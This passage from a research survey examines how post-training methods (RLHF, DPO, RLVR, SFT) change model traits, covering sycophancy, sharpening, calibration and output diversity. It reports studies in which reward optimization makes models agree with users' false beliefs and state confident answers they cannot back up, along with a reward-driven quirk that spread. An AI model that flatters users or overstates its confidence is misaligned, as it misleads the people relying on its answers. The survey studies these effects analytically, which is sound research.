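| 4 | 76% | 0.3% |

In the last column, the same reward and starting model produce a rise at one strength and a fall at another, so two laboratories with identical preference data could report opposite shifts. A more familiar reversal is in response quality. According to Raheja and Pochhi, as a model moves further from its starting point, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the quality it is supposed to measure peaks and then declines.

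Reweighting the starting model's responses cannot change the share that have a trait if all of them have it or none do, because the covariance is then zero. The shift for a yes-or-no trait is proportional to the share of responses with it multiplied by the share without it, so the shift is largest when the starting model is evenly split. With a reward advantage of 0.5 at strength 1, a trait that starts at 1% reaches only 1.6%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy should barely grow on questions where the model already gives the same answer whatever the user believes.

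A low starting share does less to keep a trait rare when optimization is strong. If the multiplier is 1,000 instead of 1.65, a trait that starts at 1% ends at 91%. A rare trait therefore stays rare only if the product of reward advantage and optimization strength is small.

### Tests of the prediction

The growth of sycophancy depends on whether agreeing with a false belief earns more reward than correcting it. Shapira and colleagues took questions from factual benchmarks and added either a user's mistaken guess ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer. They generated 128 responses to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user in half of them and correct the user in the other half. They scored the responses using three public reward models with up to 7 billion parameters.

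Agreement earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although they differ in design and more than tenfold in size. This is some evidence that reward models trained on human preferences share a bias, which would make the same shifts recur across models. Tone may explain part of the difference in reward, because the instruction to support the user probably produced warmer, less hedged answers, and the experiment did not control for this.

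Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gaps predict behaviour, using best-of-N selection, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They proved a similar covariance theorem for this procedure, and it is exact because best-of-N involves no training that might fall short. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the false belief more often on prompts where agreement had earned more reward, and less often on the remaining prompts.

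This result was partly guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gaps and selected the responses. But it does show that gaps measured on responses one model wrote to specification carry over to another model's ordinary responses.

A test on a model trained with RLHF is less conclusive. The model was more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from, although correction received higher reward on most prompts, which would suggest a fall in sycophancy if every prompt counted equally. The rise is still consistent with the theorem, because a prompt counts for more if the reward gap is large or the model's answers vary. But the test compared only one pair of models, so the result could also have other causes.

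The bias must come from the people who compare the responses, but knowing which response they usually prefer is not enough to predict the direction of the bias. In the standard reward model, the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. People then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the ordinary responses and −4.6 for the bad ones, giving a weighted average of about −0.09, so agreement earns less reward on average than correction.

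OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from commercial models. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and kept rising in later releases. The company compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not, which amounts to the theorem's comparison of averages. A reward intended to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of ChatGPT's optional styles, favoured the responses with either word in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI looked for such a reward because "goblin" had already become common, so the case explains a known result and does not count as a successful prediction.

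The habit also spread beyond the prompts on which training had rewarded it. Mentions of goblins and gremlins grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. The theorem does not predict this because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts can change its responses to others.

### Sharpening

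The formula also explains sharpening, the concentration of a model's probability on fewer, higher-reward responses. Because the reward is in the exponent, a small difference in reward can make one response far more probable than another. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give an example with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, a common setting that corresponds to a strength of 1,000. If two responses start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, the optimum makes it more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. On this account, the loss of variety is the correct solution to the problem developers set, so better training would bring the model closer to it.

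In RLVR, every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. Training makes wrong answers less likely, but because correct answers earn equal rewards, the odds between any two of them stay the same under the formula. If the starting model produces one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimal model, at any strength.

The starting model's probabilities can also outweigh people's preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses the case in which a response's optimal probability is proportional to its starting probability times the share of people who prefer it. If the starting model gives an answer 1% of the time and 60% of people prefer it to the only alternative, the trained model gives it about 1.5% of the time. A prediction that the answer would become more common would be correct, even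 though the trained model still rarely gives it.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards by asking a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarding either answer equally. In all but one run with the standard objective, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. According to the formula, the odds between 1 and 2 should not have changed. The runs that settled on 2 are especially hard to attribute to the objective. Some of the collapse must come from the training process, for example from chance differences in which answer the model sampled early on.

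Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective causes mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a limit on collapse that needs careful tuning. This is compatible with the analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues. The optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward response if there is no penalty, and the strength of any penalty determines how far the model moves toward that extreme.

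Annotators tend to favour text that reads as familiar, which adds to the effect. *Verbalized Sampling* identifies this "typicality bias" in preference data. If the bias makes the reward rise with the logarithm of a response's starting probability, the formula raises that probability to a power greater than one. Suppose the power is two and three responses start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Squaring and renormalizing gives 78%, 20% and 2%, so the most common response gains even though nobody judged it more accurate or more useful.

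The formula allows exceptions to sharpening. If a response with a 10% share scores 0.5 higher than the only alternative, moderate optimization makes the model more varied. The two responses become equally likely at an optimization strength of about 4.4, and beyond that the once-rare response becomes the more likely one and variety falls. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models are sometimes more varied than the data they are supposed to match, depending on the model and dataset.

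### Where the formula stops applying

The theorem describes a model that has reached the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run that generated over 100 million responses in four weeks. Capabilities showed no sign of a plateau as the company added computing power. A reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons also adds errors, which training can exploit.

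Some recipes also change the objective. According to *SAGE* (2026), several groups working on RLVR have removed the KL penalty or replaced it with another kind. In the formula for the optimum, weakening the penalty cannot make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. *SAGE* reports that in practice it can widen the range of solutions a model finds, although it often makes training unstable. The formula leaves out which solutions the model happens to try during training, and that matters here.

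DPO starts from the same formula, but Raheja and Pochhi point out that the KL constraint applies only at the optimal solution, so DPO can overfit more easily than reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty. *ECHO* (2026) found another side effect of training on preference pairs in models from 17 base-model lineages. Training shifts the network's final internal state in the same way for preferred and rejected responses. The loss depends on the difference between the two, so it barely penalizes a shift they share. Once the shift makes one token more likely than those the base model would otherwise predict, the output can collapse, even while the model still ranks new pairs correctly. This effect recurs across models, but it comes from the loss rather than from anything the preferences reward, so scoring the starting model's responses would not reveal it.

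SFT makes the example responses more probable rather than optimizing a reward, so a metric tends to move toward its average in the examples. If the examples are longer than the model's own answers, the answers get longer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the asymmetry of the KL divergence to explain how SFT differs from reinforcement learning. SFT penalizes a model for missing anything in the examples, which encourages it to spread its probability over all of them. Reinforcement learning only requires the model to put its probability somewhere that earns a high reward.

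The covariance theorem does not apply to SFT, which matters for any comparison between a base model and a finished one. In the Instruct branch of Olmo 3, for example, the large drop in unsafe answers came from SFT. To predict that drop, a forecaster would have to look at the example responses used in SFT, if the developer has published them.

### Developers change the reward

Developers can stop or reverse a metric's movement by changing the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate that the smallest change that stops sycophancy from growing is a fixed penalty on agreement with false beliefs. In the example of the trait that starts at 30% and earns 0.5 more reward, a penalty of 0.5 keeps its share at 30%, and a penalty of 1 lowers it to 21% at strength 1. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting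 a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N responses less sycophantic.

Developers can counteract sharpening in a similar way. GX-Chen and colleagues raised the reward of rare but good responses just enough to make all good responses equally likely at the optimum. With this change, many of the models trained to pick 1 or 2 learned to give both almost equally often. The prediction that reinforcement learning reduces variety would have been safe for the standard objective but poor for the modified one, even though both reward the same two answers.

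A correction can come too late for a model already in training. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered such mentions out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions. Someone forecasting from past releases would have correctly predicted another rise for GPT-5.5, but would have had little reason to predict one for a model trained entirely after the correction.

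A base rate for a fault that developers know about therefore needs a date, and cases from before they corrected it should count for less. Base rates are probably steadier for traits that developers want or that nobody has noticed, because nobody is trying to reverse those traits.

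## Does post-training make a model's confidence less accurate?

Sharpening moves a model's probability onto fewer answers, so it should also make the model more confident. This doesn't worsen calibration if accuracy rises by the same amount, but researchers have mostly found that accuracy doesn't rise as much. Worse calibration is one of the best-documented effects of post-training, although the size and sometimes the direction of the change depend on how researchers measure confidence and what the training rewards.

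### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

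Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It has 60% confidence in the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. After post-training, the model has 95% confidence in every answer and gets 75 right. Accuracy has risen from 69% to 75%, but the ECE has more than doubled, to 0.20.

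Overconfidence and underconfidence both raise ECE, so predicting that ECE will rise is different from predicting that the model will become overconfident. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. If a model had 69% confidence in every answer and 69% of its answers were right, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find the wrong ones.

Researchers measure confidence in three ways. They can take the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer, which is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. They can ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "somewhat high". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out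 that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, and vice versa.

### The early findings

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) traces the evidence that post-training harms calibration to three papers. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that RLHF made calibration worse. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 reported the same effect in 2023. Later that year, Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of models trained with RLHF was better calibrated than their token probabilities, which suggested that asking these models for their confidence could recover some of the lost information.

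Few developers have followed OpenAI's example of publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3. Most later evidence therefore comes from outside researchers who test open models.

### A theory of when calibration survives

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, November 2025) offers an explanation for these findings. The paper measures a model's confidence by sampling answers to the same question repeatedly, grouping those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and taking the share of samples in the largest group. Pretraining does not explicitly optimize for this share to match the model's accuracy.

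The argument starts from cross-entropy loss, the quantity that pretraining minimizes. For a given answer, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we ignore differences in wording and treat all other answers as one, the average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability of every wording of the top answer until they total 60%, and raising the rest in proportion, reduces the loss to 0.673. If no adjustment of this kind would reduce a model's loss, the model must be calibrated.

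Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of this step. A model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence in its most probable answer would lower the loss. The rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn. It also assumes that the model has information about how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token, which it needs to make the adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make the adjustment given this information, but not that training would produce one.

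They draw three predictions from the theory:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated.
- Training that does not minimize cross-entropy, such as RLHF, DPO or RLVR, can break calibration. SFT does minimize it, so the theory gives no reason to expect damage from SFT.
- Chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, can break calibration, because the model usually cannot predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

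The prediction about reinforcement learning is weaker than it may look. Nakkiran and colleagues write that they have no reason to expect calibration in such models, "although our theory does not preclude it", so a well-calibrated RLHF model would not have refuted them. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that this training "systematically breaks" calibration. They also acknowledge that the predictions are "not entirely novel", because earlier papers had made versions of them with varying amounts of evidence. They say they contribute a single explanation for the three effects and stronger evidence that the effects are real.

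### More than 650 evaluations

To test the predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues evaluated base and post-trained models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Each prompt contained five solved examples and called for a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought. They drew 50 responses to each question and compared the share that gave the most common answer with how often that answer was right. In all, they evaluated more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and response style.

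Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated and usually overconfident. The pattern holds across datasets and response styles, but the models come from only four companies.

Comparing a base model with the finished one can't show which stage of post-training changed its calibration, so it is more informative to test one model after each stage. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and another after SFT and DPO. The DPO model was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. This supports the theory more specifically than a general decline would, because if all fine-tuning harmed calibration equally, the SFT model would have been damaged too.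 However, the comparison covers only one model lineage.

*The Alignment Paradox* reports that in Tülu 3, an open model family that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama, SFT alone raised the share of confident wrong answers from 0.28% to 1.16%, with answer length held nearly constant. This does not directly contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, because a model that becomes more confident in general will make more confident errors even if it stays calibrated. The cross-entropy argument also implies calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and SFT examples may differ greatly from trivia questions. Still, a forecaster should not assume that SFT leaves confidence unchanged.

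In a more direct test of the proposed mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for base Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Each add-on learned to predict, from the question alone, how its model's answers would be distributed. The theory implies that calibration should be good where this distribution is easy to learn. On grade-school mathematics problems, models whose add-ons predicted their answers well were also better calibrated. The add-on doesn't need the correct answers, so how well it predicts the model's answers can be used to estimate calibration without measuring it directly.

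### When the model reasons first

With chain-of-thought, both base and post-trained models were underconfident on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, which is the reverse of the usual error. If 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the most common answer is correct, but agreement, and therefore confidence, is only 60%. When this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far lower. With chain-of-thought on a harder set of competition problems, base models were again underconfident, but post-trained models were overconfident.

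If a base model is underconfident, training that makes its answers agree more often can raise its confidence towards its accuracy, which lowers the expected calibration error (ECE). Forecasters should therefore be much less sure that post-training will harm calibration on easy problems with chain-of-thought than on trivia questions with one-word answers.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

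Nakkiran and colleagues did not test stated confidence, and they left out multiple-choice questions because others had already studied them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cover both. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They ran the post-trained models once with the chat template and once with the base model's plain prompt. The table shows ECE, so lower is better.

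| Model | Token probabilities: base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template | Stated percentage: base | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
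| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Calibration got worse by both measures in all six models, though these come from only three families. For token probabilities, training raised ECE by 13 points on average and the chat template added another 3. Accuracy rose by about 4 points from training and 1 from the template. Calibration also got worse in every model under two other ways of asking for confidence, a verbal scale and the probability of the word "true".

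Base models' stated confidence is poorly calibrated, despite the common claim that base models are well calibrated. Their errors, 0.17 to 0.52, are larger than most of the post-trained models' errors for token probabilities. This is partly because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options in turn. Token probabilities over the options add up to 100%, but stated percentages don't have to. A model that answers "90%" every time has an ECE of 0.65, because only one option in four is right. This design may also explain why stated confidence was so much worse calibrated than token probabilities here, whereas Tian and colleagues found it better calibrated.

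Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher for the assistant's answer in all six models and with all three ways of asking. The average difference was 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 27 for the verbal scale. Moving the model's answer into the user's turn therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining. The experiment compared the two placements only in models that were already post-trained, so it does not show how much of the difference post-training caused. Two researchers could also report quite different calibration for the same model if they placed its answer in different turns.

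Work on Llama 2 suggests that post-training also makes confidence more sensitive to wording. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well the variation among repeated answers separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On trivia questions, the base model scored 87.5 and the chat model 79.2. Spreading the same 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question raised the chat model's score to 83.6 and barely changed the base model's. The chat model's confidence had therefore become less informative, although this scale does not measure calibration error, which is how far confidence is too high or too low.

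### Reinforcement learning

Rewarding correct answers discourages calibrated sampling. Suppose a model gives answer A in 60% of its samples and answer B in 40%, and these shares match each answer's chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always giving A would raise the average to 0.60, so the reward favours complete agreement on an answer that is right only 60% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this as an incentive to guess when uncertain.

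In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Better accuracy can lower the ECE even as confidence grows, so they also computed the error using only the bins in which confidence exceeded accuracy, and found that it rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

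Ma and colleagues call this overconfidence a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses for being correct. They claim to prove that the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. That is true only if just one response is correct, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. The claim also doesn't explain confidence in wrong answers, since a model that always answered correctly would deserve full confidence. They suggest that this arises because extreme confidence learned on the training problems carries over to similar new problems, where the same answer may be wrong.

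They also report that every model they tested before RLVR was already overconfident in mathematics, with an ECE above 0.3 on problems from another competition. They call these "base models", meaning the starting point for RLVR. The version they trained, Qwen3-8B in its "non-thinking" mode, had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found. It shows that overconfidence in mathematics can precede RLVR, but not that it comes from pretraining.

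Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect from ordinary RLHF in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*. They applied it to two models that had already been post-trained, and measured the token probabilities of the final answers on two sets of arithmetic problems. ECE rose in all four cases, by between 2 and 8 points. Accuracy fell in all four as well, so some of the rise in ECE came from worse answers rather than greater confidence. The largest rise in ECE was 8 points, for Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, where accuracy fell by 7 points.

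In the same experiment, a method that rewards a model for being confident did not always raise the ECE. With reinforcement learning, it lowered the ECE slightly on both sets for Qwen and raised it slightly on both for Gemma 2 2B. With DPO, it raised the ECE in three cases out of four. Van Niekerk and colleagues rank several chains of reasoning by the model's confidence in the final answer, so the method can also teach the model to reason better, which brings its accuracy closer to its confidence.

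Rewards designed to worsen calibration sometimes have little effect. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. After 750 steps, its ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions had risen from 0.097 to 0.103. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so the result does not show the collapse named in the title. Sahoo notes that the model often resisted the planted answers and that the training was short.

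### Training that improves calibration

Developers can also reward calibration itself. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes RLCR, a method in which the model states a confidence figure along with its answer. Training rewards correct answers and subtracts a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated figure and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average penalty is lowest when the stated figure matches the answer's chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

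Ma and colleagues found that RLCR and a similar method reduced calibration error but produced less accurate models than ordinary RLVR. They attribute this to a conflict between the two goals, because when a model is overconfident, the change that most improves accuracy tends to worsen calibration. Their own method rewards the reasoning and the confidence figure separately. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR.

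Training can also target agreement among samples. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) gives correct responses extra reward when they agree with the model's other responses to the same question, and incorrect responses extra reward when they disagree. In tests on three model families, this reduced average ECE by up to 57% relative to the starting model.

Developers can repair calibration after preference training. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on the correct answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions. ECE fell from 14–20% to 2–7%, and it also fell on a dataset not used in training. The method is a kind of SFT, so this fits the view that cross-entropy loss favours calibration. But when they also trained on the text of the questions, accuracy rose much further, to 83–91%, while ECE was higher,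 at 9–12%, so minimizing cross-entropy on a small dataset does not guarantee calibration on new questions.

The four starting models do not belong in a base rate for how often post-training harms calibration, because Xiao and colleagues chose them for their poor calibration. The researchers left out Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent in their tests.

### The record so far

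The table counts model families rather than models or datasets, because two sizes of Qwen3 share most of their training recipe. The last column gives a reasonable range for the probability that calibration gets worse in a new case of the same kind.

| Training | Kind of confidence | Families that got worse | Families that improved | Base rate for "worse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All post-training, base against finished | Token probabilities | 5 (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, GPT-4, Anthropic's 2022 models) | 0 | 80–95% |
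| All post-training, base against finished | Agreement among samples, direct answers | 4, in pooled results (Meta, Alibaba, Google, Mistral) | 0 | 75–95% |
| All post-training, base against finished | Stated confidence | 3 (Llama, Qwen, Gemma) | 0 | 65–90% |
| SFT alone | Agreement or token probabilities | Unclear: little harm in Mistral, more confident errors in Tülu 3 | 0 | 35–65% |
| RLHF or DPO alone | Agreement or token probabilities | 3 (Mistral, Qwen, Gemma) | 0 | 65–90% |
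| RLVR with a reward only for correctness | Confidence in mathematics answers | 1 (Qwen) | 0 | 60–85% |
| Training that targets calibration | All three kinds | 0 | At least 4 (Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen) | 5–20% |

The ranges involve judgement. Counting each developer once, the evidence for post-training as a whole covers six cases, and calibration got worse in all of them. Six cases are too few to justify a base rate of 100%. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary case in each direction, which gives seven out of eight, or 88%. Even a true rate of 61% would produce six out of six about one time in twenty. The incentive to guess makes a rate that low unlikely, but researchers are more likely to investigate and publish a decline than no change. A range of 75% to 95% for ordinary post-training allows for both.

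The ranges for single stages are based on fewer model families and depend more on the argument about incentives. None of them applies to chain-of-thought on easy problems, where a base rate near 50% is safer because underconfident base models leave room for improvement. The lowest range, for training that targets calibration, probably makes such training look better than it is, because most of the results come from papers that introduce a new method.

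A forecaster usually cannot tell which row applies to a new commercial model. Any large developer can afford calibration-aware training, and a company that doesn't report calibration may also not disclose the training that improved it. This is a reason to choose a figure near the bottom of the range for a commercial release in 2026, and a figure nearer the top for an open model whose published recipe has no calibration reward.

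## Does post-training make a model's outputs less varied?

The base rate for "post-training reduces diversity" depends on which kind of diversity the prediction is about. Sharpening makes a model give the same answer to a repeated question more often, which raises its measured confidence and should make its answers less varied. Researchers almost always find less variety when they compare the meanings of the answers, but they often find more variety in the same models when they count different words and phrases.

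### Measuring variety

Suppose someone asks a model four times for a French city to visit, and it answers "Visit Lyon", "Lyon would suit you well", "How about a weekend in Lyon?" and "Go to Geneva". This set scores differently on three kinds of diversity:

- Lexical diversity is variety of wording. The answers contain 14 different words out of 16, or 88%.
- Semantic diversity is variety of meaning. There are two different cities in four answers, or 50%.
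- Quality-filtered diversity counts only acceptable answers. Geneva is in Switzerland, which leaves one acceptable city in four answers, or 25%.

A second model answers "Go to Lyon", "Go to Nice", "Go to Lille" and "Go to Geneva". Its scores are 50%, 100% and 75%. If the second model were a base model and the first its finished version, post-training would have raised lexical diversity and lowered the other two scores.

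Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity in the Olmo 3 family with four automatic scores, each computed on 16 answers to the same prompt. The lexical score is the number of different words and short phrases divided by the number expected from random draws of the same length. The semantic score uses a separate network to turn each answer into a vector, then averages the distance between pairs of vectors. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. The Vendi score converts the same distances into an effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16, so a fall in both the semantic and Vendi scores is a single finding. The logical score, computed with a classifier, is near 0 if the answers imply each other, near 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if they mostly contradict each other.

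### The early findings

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential early experiment from 2023, in which Kirk and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarize text, some with SFT and some with RLHF. The RLHF summaries were less varied in both wording and meaning than the SFT summaries. Kirk and colleagues found this loss of variety both among repeated answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts.

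In 2025, West and Potts found that base models produce more varied outputs than post-trained ones. *Artificial Hivemind*, also from 2025, found that post-trained models across many families and sizes produce very similar outputs. The second finding cannot count towards a base rate because it covers only post-trained models, and measuring a change also requires the base models' scores.

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers to each of a set of open-ended chat prompts and grouped the answers by meaning. The base version of Llama 3 8B gave an average of 8.1 different answers out of ten, and the instruct version gave 2.6. A reward model gave the base version's answers an average score of 1.3 and the instruct version's 7.6.

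### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7B model: the base, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested topics. For the Think models, they removed the written reasoning and scored only the final answer.

The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

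| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both finished models scored lower than the base on all 15 tasks. The average score fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct, and the effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. All models used the same sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. This temperature was lower than the one recommended for the base model. At the recommended temperature, the base model's diversity would have been slightly higher and the drop slightly larger.

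Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss in Think to the narrower range of sources behind its SFT examples. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether they include written reasoning.

The −38 for Instruct also includes a rise in diversity. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, and this second round raised semantic diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks. A prediction that SFT reduces diversity is therefore right about Instruct relative to the base model, but wrong relative to the Think SFT model it started from.

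DPO lowered semantic diversity on 12 tasks in Think and 14 in Instruct. The drop was much smaller in Think, which had little diversity left before DPO. Reinforcement learning, the last stage in both branches, raised semantic diversity on 13 tasks in Think but lowered it on 12 in Instruct.

The RL-Zero result is harder to predict from the training objective. The objective had no KL penalty to limit how concentrated the outputs became, yet the RL-Zero models lost little variety. They also improved much less than Instruct and Think. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they got 50% to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. They may have kept the base model's variety largely because training changed them so little.

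Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning causes the loss of diversity, by making the Think models answer without it. They conclude that diversity does not recover, which holds for most tasks but not for summaries of Reddit posts. On those, the finished Think model's semantic diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Some of the recovered variety may come from mistakes, because quality also fell. A judge model preferred 38% of the summaries to a reference summary when the model wrote out its reasoning, but only 13% when it did not.

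### Wording and meaning can move in opposite directions

Story writing gives the clearest case of a sign that depends on the metric.

| Score for 16 stories from one prompt | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of different stories | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Logical diversity | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

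The finished models use a wider range of words and phrases than the base model, but their stories resemble each other more. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. The lexical score pools all 16 stories, so repetition within a story lowers it even if the stories are all different. Repetition by the base model could therefore account for part of the rise in lexical score. At the higher recommended temperature, the base model scored 0.36, still less than half the finished models' score.

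Lexical diversity rose on ten of the 15 tasks and fell on the other five, with the same split in both branches. The five were two sets of programming problems, two sets of mathematics problems and one set of news summaries.

The direction also depends on the training stage. DPO raised lexical diversity in 25 of the 30 comparisons (15 tasks in two branches) and lowered semantic diversity in 26. Reinforcement learning then lowered lexical diversity in 27. In the Think branch, reinforcement learning made the answers more varied in meaning but less varied in wording, the reverse of the pattern in the stories. A prediction that "DPO reduces diversity" would be correct in about 87% of comparisons for semantic diversity and at most 17% for lexical diversity, although both scores were computed on the same answers.

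### More good answers, but less variety among them

Shypula and colleagues argue that a diversity score should take quality into account, because random text is extremely varied but useless. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, in its simplest form divides the number of different acceptable outputs by the total number of outputs.

They applied it to 108 open-ended programming prompts that each describe an input and let the model decide what to do with it. A model wrote 32 programs for each prompt. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs. These tests avoid having one language model judge another. The 100 story prompts had no such test, so GPT-4.1 mini rated the stories' quality and similarity.

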